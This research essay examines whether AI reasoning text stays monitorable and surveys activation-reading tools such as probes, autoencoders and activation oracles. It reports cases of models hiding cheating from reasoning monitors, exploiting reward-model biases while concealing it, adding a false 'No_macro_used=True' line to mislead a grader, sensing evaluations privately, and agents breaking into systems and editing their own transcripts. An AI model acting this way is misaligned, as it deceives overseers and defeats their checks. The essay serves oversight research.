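Training models to write better reasoning, or penalising them when the reasoning contains something bad, may not solve the problem, because a model can avoid the penalty by changing only what it writes. Lanham warned about this in 2022. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, and under enough pressure it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

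Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's written reasoning. Guan and colleagues note that penalizing bad final answers can change the reasoning too, because the same model writes both. If a line of thought often leads to a penalized answer, training may remove the thought along with the answer. Length penalties have a similar effect, because the model can drop a remark that would have helped a monitor without losing any reward.

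The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It allows for exceptions because rewarding good individual steps might make models safer in other ways, even if it makes monitoring somewhat harder. The Forum also doesn't recommend that companies publish their models' raw chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push companies to clean up the text. Without the raw text, outsiders have to rely on summaries and the companies' own tests.

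If a new model's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, the developer can't safely fix this by rewarding the model for confessing more, because the model might learn to write whatever earns the reward. That would raise its monitorability score whether or not the confessions were true. OpenAI is looking for training methods that avoid this problem. It is also investigating monitors that read activations, which training has put under less pressure to look good to a reader.

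## How far activations can now be read

Hroššo compared text, which people might partly misread, with activations, which they understood almost nothing about. That was a fair comparison in March 2023. Researchers have since built tools for answering particular questions about a model's activations, and a few that describe activations in sentences. On some tasks, researchers can already predict a model's behaviour better with these tools than from its text. But none of the tools makes activations as easy to read as text, and the ones that produce sentences again raise the worry that a model may not use words as people do.

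### One question at a time

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that answers one question about an activation. Suppose we want to know whether a model is about to refuse a request. We collect activations from many requests, label each one by whether the model went on to refuse, and look for a list of numbers w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 for everything else. Here h is the activation and p is the estimated probability of a refusal. A trained probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes h anyway.

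In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes with readers of text on this question. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models whose extra training in mathematics and science had weakened their safety training. The models' reasoning often suggested both refusal and compliance. One model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway.

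Their score, F1, combines precision P, the share of predicted refusals that really were refusals, with recall R, the share of real refusals that the monitor predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for a model with 7 billion weights on three sets of harmful requests. The text monitors were a small GPT model, a language model trained on the same examples as the probe, and classifiers built to recognise harmful text.

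| Requests | Guessing | Best text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |

The probe, which learned from 100 labelled examples, also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied the same examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the kind of response the model would give up to 50 sentences later.

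The probe's lead was smaller on two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The probe still had the higher F1 on both (56.3 against 44.0 and 58.0 against 52.4). But on a measure that covers every possible alarm threshold, the best text classifier was about level with the probe on one model (53.2 against 52.7) and ahead on the other (61.1 against 54.2). All these results concern one kind of behaviour, in models that often wrote contradictory reasoning about it.

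The result still counts against premise 4 if "harder to read" means "less useful for prediction", but not if it means "harder to understand". We can use a probe to monitor an activation without understanding it, since a p of 0.9 indicates what the model will probably do but not why. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what to probe for. A person who reads a chain of thought to check for refusals might notice a plan to copy files to another server, but a probe for refusals would never detect it. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, and rarer behaviours provide fewer real ones.

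Probes work well as a first check that takes little compute, and companies use them that way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring at the company that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer, and ends with people. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) comes with a clear internal signal that its probes can detect.

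### Features and the links between them

A sparse autoencoder is a way to look inside an activation without choosing the question first. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Nearly all of the a's are zero for any one activation. Researchers call each direction a feature, and they work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. If those texts are all recipes with chocolate in them, the feature probably has something to do with chocolate in recipes.

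Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a feature of that kind in an audit at Anthropic, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

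The sparse autoencoder had features for some individual biases, but none for the idea that connected them, that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in how it was scored. An autoencoder learns features for concepts common in its training text, and this one was trained on general text. In earlier work, auditors succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the documents about the fictional study. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which documents to include.

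Attribution graphs connect features and estimate how much each one contributed to a particular output, so a researcher can trace a computation from the question to the answer. Anthropic used this method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, though the model then described carrying the 1. Nobody could have discovered that this description was false by reading the text more carefully. But the method took hours of work for a short prompt and recovered only part of the computation. Anthropic says that trained researchers still have to interpret the graphs.

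Simpler methods, such as the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's interpretability team, give a list of words. The lens applies one matrix per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Chalmers's objection that a list of active concepts can't show what the model is thinking about them applies here too.

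### Sentences from numbers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that produces sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation h, in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The activation reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and tries to produce the original activation.

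Nobody knows what an activation really contains, so nobody can mark the explanation directly. The researchers mark the reconstruction instead. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. If the explanation z leaves out something important about the activation h, the reconstruction is less accurate and the loss goes up. The reconstructor learns to predict activations from explanations by supervised learning on pairs of the two. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a closer reconstruction.

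To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the trained system gets that down to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

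Training from plain copies didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

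That leaves between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, and we can't tell from the score whether the missing part matters for safety. Some loss is inevitable, because 500 tokens at 17 bits each can carry at most 8,500 bits, while an activation of 8,000 numbers can hold up to 128,000. On five tests where the researchers knew roughly what the activation should contain, the explanations became more informative as the score rose, but the gains were sometimes small. In one classification test, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%.

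### From rabbit to mouse

A plausible explanation could be just a good guess from context, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model's behavior by changing an explanation. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

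The researchers edited that explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

Δ is a direction that leads from the rabbit plan towards the mouse plan. They added it to the model's own activation at the line break, and nowhere else:

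h → h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A typical result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright instead of pushing it in a direction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where researchers had already located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be spread over several tokens or sit mainly in another layer, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

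The successes might have a simpler explanation, which is that adding a vector made from a text full of the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but also included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and made a new direction from the difference between the original and edited versions. Adding this direction made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random one did, although the edit hadn't told it to write any particular number. However, the result was fragile, and the set-up didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

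### Suspicions that stay out of the text

Anthropic tests how Claude behaves when it has the chance to do harm, and the tests are less informative if Claude knows that nothing is at stake. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle and expressed no suspicion about the scenario in its written reasoning, but an explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

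To measure this across many tests, the researchers ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic reports that 16% of transcripts counted as aware in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, though the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for ordinary conversations with users. Measured awareness was above 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test.

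A rule that needs only one positive out of 50 can produce false alarms easily. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test for no reason, the rule would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5% of transcripts. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. They treat that 4% as a rough level of noise, so 16% and 26% are well above it.

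Nobody can check directly what Opus believed, but the measurements changed as expected. They rose when researchers pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and fell when researchers pushed the activations away from it. They also tended to fall when another model rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, though some of those changes were small enough to be chance.

In the blackmail test, by contrast, the model voiced its suspicion more often than the verbalizer detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the explanations didn't mention this suspicion even right next to a sentence in which the model wrote that it was being tested, which a person reading the text would have found.

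In another case the text was actively misleading. Researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to do a programming task without macros. It used a macro anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, but the model wrote nothing about that motive. A reader could have caught the lie by checking the code, but would have had to guess the reason for it.

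### Where the explanations go wrong

The explanations contain many false claims. For the carrot couplet, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that false claims were usually still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

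An overseer wants claims about what the model was planning, but errors in those claims are much harder to catch than false quotations, which anyone can check against the prompt. We don't know whether the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

So the researchers use explanations to suggest hypotheses and then look for other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations of its activations mentioned Russian long before anything in the conversation hinted at it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was really Russian. This clue, which was missing from the model's text, led the team to search the training data, where they could verify that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

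In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. It contained features for numbers ending in 91 from the moment the model read the question, and these outweighed the feature for the tool's result. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

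The audit of the misaligned Haiku gives some idea of how much these methods help an overseer. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time when it used the verbalizer, compared with less than 3% for auditors that had only other tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The layer also mattered a great deal. A verbalizer trained two-thirds of the way up the network often mentioned individual biases but never the motive behind them.

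Another obstacle is the amount of text the verbalizer produces. It writes around 500 tokens about each activation, so explaining a single layer across a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to explain transcripts much longer than that. Even if the verbalizer were perfect, a person would have far more to read than with a chain of thought, where an overseer reads only the tokens the model wrote.

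### The objection again

The commenter asked Hroššo whether a language model uses words as we do. That question applies equally to the verbalizer, which is also a language model and writes in English.

Nothing in the loss requires it to. Take any reversible code C, such as one that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they appear. Suppose the verbalizer writes C(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the code before it reads. The reconstruction is

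AR(C⁻¹(C(z))) = AR(z)

which is exactly what it was before, so the loss is the same too. The two models would score just as well if they wrote in Base64 or in a language of their own. Rewarding them only for results creates the conditions for language drift, and in some early runs the explanations did turn into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went on rising.

The text stays readable partly because both models begin by learning from Claude's summaries in normal English, and partly because of a penalty on KL divergence, the kind of measure that Sullivan and Koller used for drift. In its usual form, the penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward when it writes text to which a reference model assigns low probability. A similar argument holds that models stay close to human usage because they first learned from human text, but here the developers also penalize drift. Fraser-Taliente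 and colleagues still think that enough training would probably end in a hidden code. They haven't seen this happen since they changed the starting point, although the quality of the writing did decline steadily.

They looked for a code by changing the explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French all made little difference. Summarising them in two or three sentences made a bigger difference, but a summary also removes real information. These results are good evidence that the wording carries little hidden information, but weaker evidence that the words have their ordinary meanings, because a paraphrase can preserve a consistent swap, such as the trading agent's use of "buy" to mean "sell". Translation is a stricter test, since a code tied to particular English words probably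 wouldn't survive it.

The couplet experiment provides evidence, which paraphrasing can't, that the verbalizer and the reconstructor use "mouse" in its ordinary sense. If the word had meant something else to them, editing it into the explanation shouldn't have made the model write about a mouse. But each experiment like this checks only a few words, and overseers care most about words such as "deceive" and "test", which they can't check with a simple rhyme.

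An overseer who relies on a verbalizer therefore has to trust a learned translation, much like an overseer who reads a chain of thought. But the verbalizer gives the model under study less opportunity to shape what the overseer reads, because that model doesn't write the explanation and isn't rewarded for how it looks.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Even if a verbalizer's answer can be taken literally, it may not describe the activation, because the verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. For example, if it is given an activation from a sentence that mentions the United States and asked about the country's currency, it might infer the country from the activation and then supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. We would not learn whether the other model had any information about the currency.

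Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer for this. One had special training to answer questions about activations, and the other, known as Patchscopes, had none. They compared both with a model that received the original text and no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers on six sets of factual questions:

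| Model | Trained verbalizer | Untrained verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral, 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage on average, so high scores on such questions don't show that a verbalizer can read a model's internal state. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on its imperfect reconstructions were about as accurate as the trained verbalizer's on most of the question sets.

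They then taught only the target model facts about fictional people, with invented foods and countries, and gave the verbalizers its activations. Both methods scored zero on every type of question. When only the verbalizer knew the facts, it should have had nothing to report, but the two methods gave the "right" answers between 12% and 50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but guessing doesn't obviously explain a score as high as 50%. The verbalizers seem to have been reporting their own knowledge as if it were the target's.

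Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, got better results by training on more varied material. An activation oracle is a model that takes in activations and answers any plain-English question about them. They trained theirs on about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words before or after an activation. On a similar test with imaginary people, oracles for three open models found about 14% of the facts, up from about 5% without training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 found 35%. These facts existed only in the weights of the model being read, so the oracles must have got some of them from its activations. The open models themselves could give over 80% of the answers when asked directly.

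Asking a model for information doesn't work if it has learned to withhold it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only question the model. However, the oracles often guess, and their answers don't show when they are guessing.

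A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained oracles too, found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. One oracle, asked why a model had answered as it did about getting past electronic locks, made up a story about a memorable brand name. An autoencoder's verbalizer gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, a question can't have suggested it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles remain hard to evaluate, because one that reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that can score as well as one that reads the model's internal state.

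Some of the same doubts apply to natural language autoencoders. Their explanations sometimes quote the prompt word for word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their basic tests. In the audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so its weights contained traces of the fictional Oxford study. This doesn't undermine the audit, which aimed to find out what Haiku had learned, because the copy had learned the same things. It matters more if we want to know what a model was processing at a particular moment, because the verbalizer might report something the model had learned but wasn't using. The experiments in which researchers changed the model's behaviour are better evidence of what it was using than any test of accuracy.

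### Why the labs are moving towards activations

A monitor that reads text can miss a bad decision if the model makes it before writing anything or while writing about something else. Training a model to put more of its reasoning into words reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the model has to compute a lot to produce each word. Overseers also can't assume that training for honest reasoning has worked if the model is trying to mislead them. On this view, the text is useful for as long as it happens to be informative, and oversight will eventually have to depend on internal states.

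The argument is sound, but it shows only that overseers will need to read activations, not that they will be able to. Most of it would hold even if every tool for reading them were useless. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers that researchers have planted in models, which a model may be unable to describe even when other methods can detect them.

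Anthropic has acted on a similar concern, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. The team therefore expects text to reveal less, which Lindsey writes makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things it wasn't allowed to do, and investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time.

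Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. Both teams have lowered their aim from understanding a network to learning particular things about it. Hroššo had a fuller kind of reading in mind for text, where a person can follow the whole message.

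*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its monitor for written reasoning, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so text alone would have been enough in that case. METR and Redwood Research later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the word "activation" and didn't find it.

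The investigators could in principle have recovered the activations, since a standard model's weights and the text it processed completely determine them. But they couldn't even query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Where an agent had altered a transcript, rerunning the model on it would have produced the activations for the altered text, so someone would have had to record the original activations while the agent was running.
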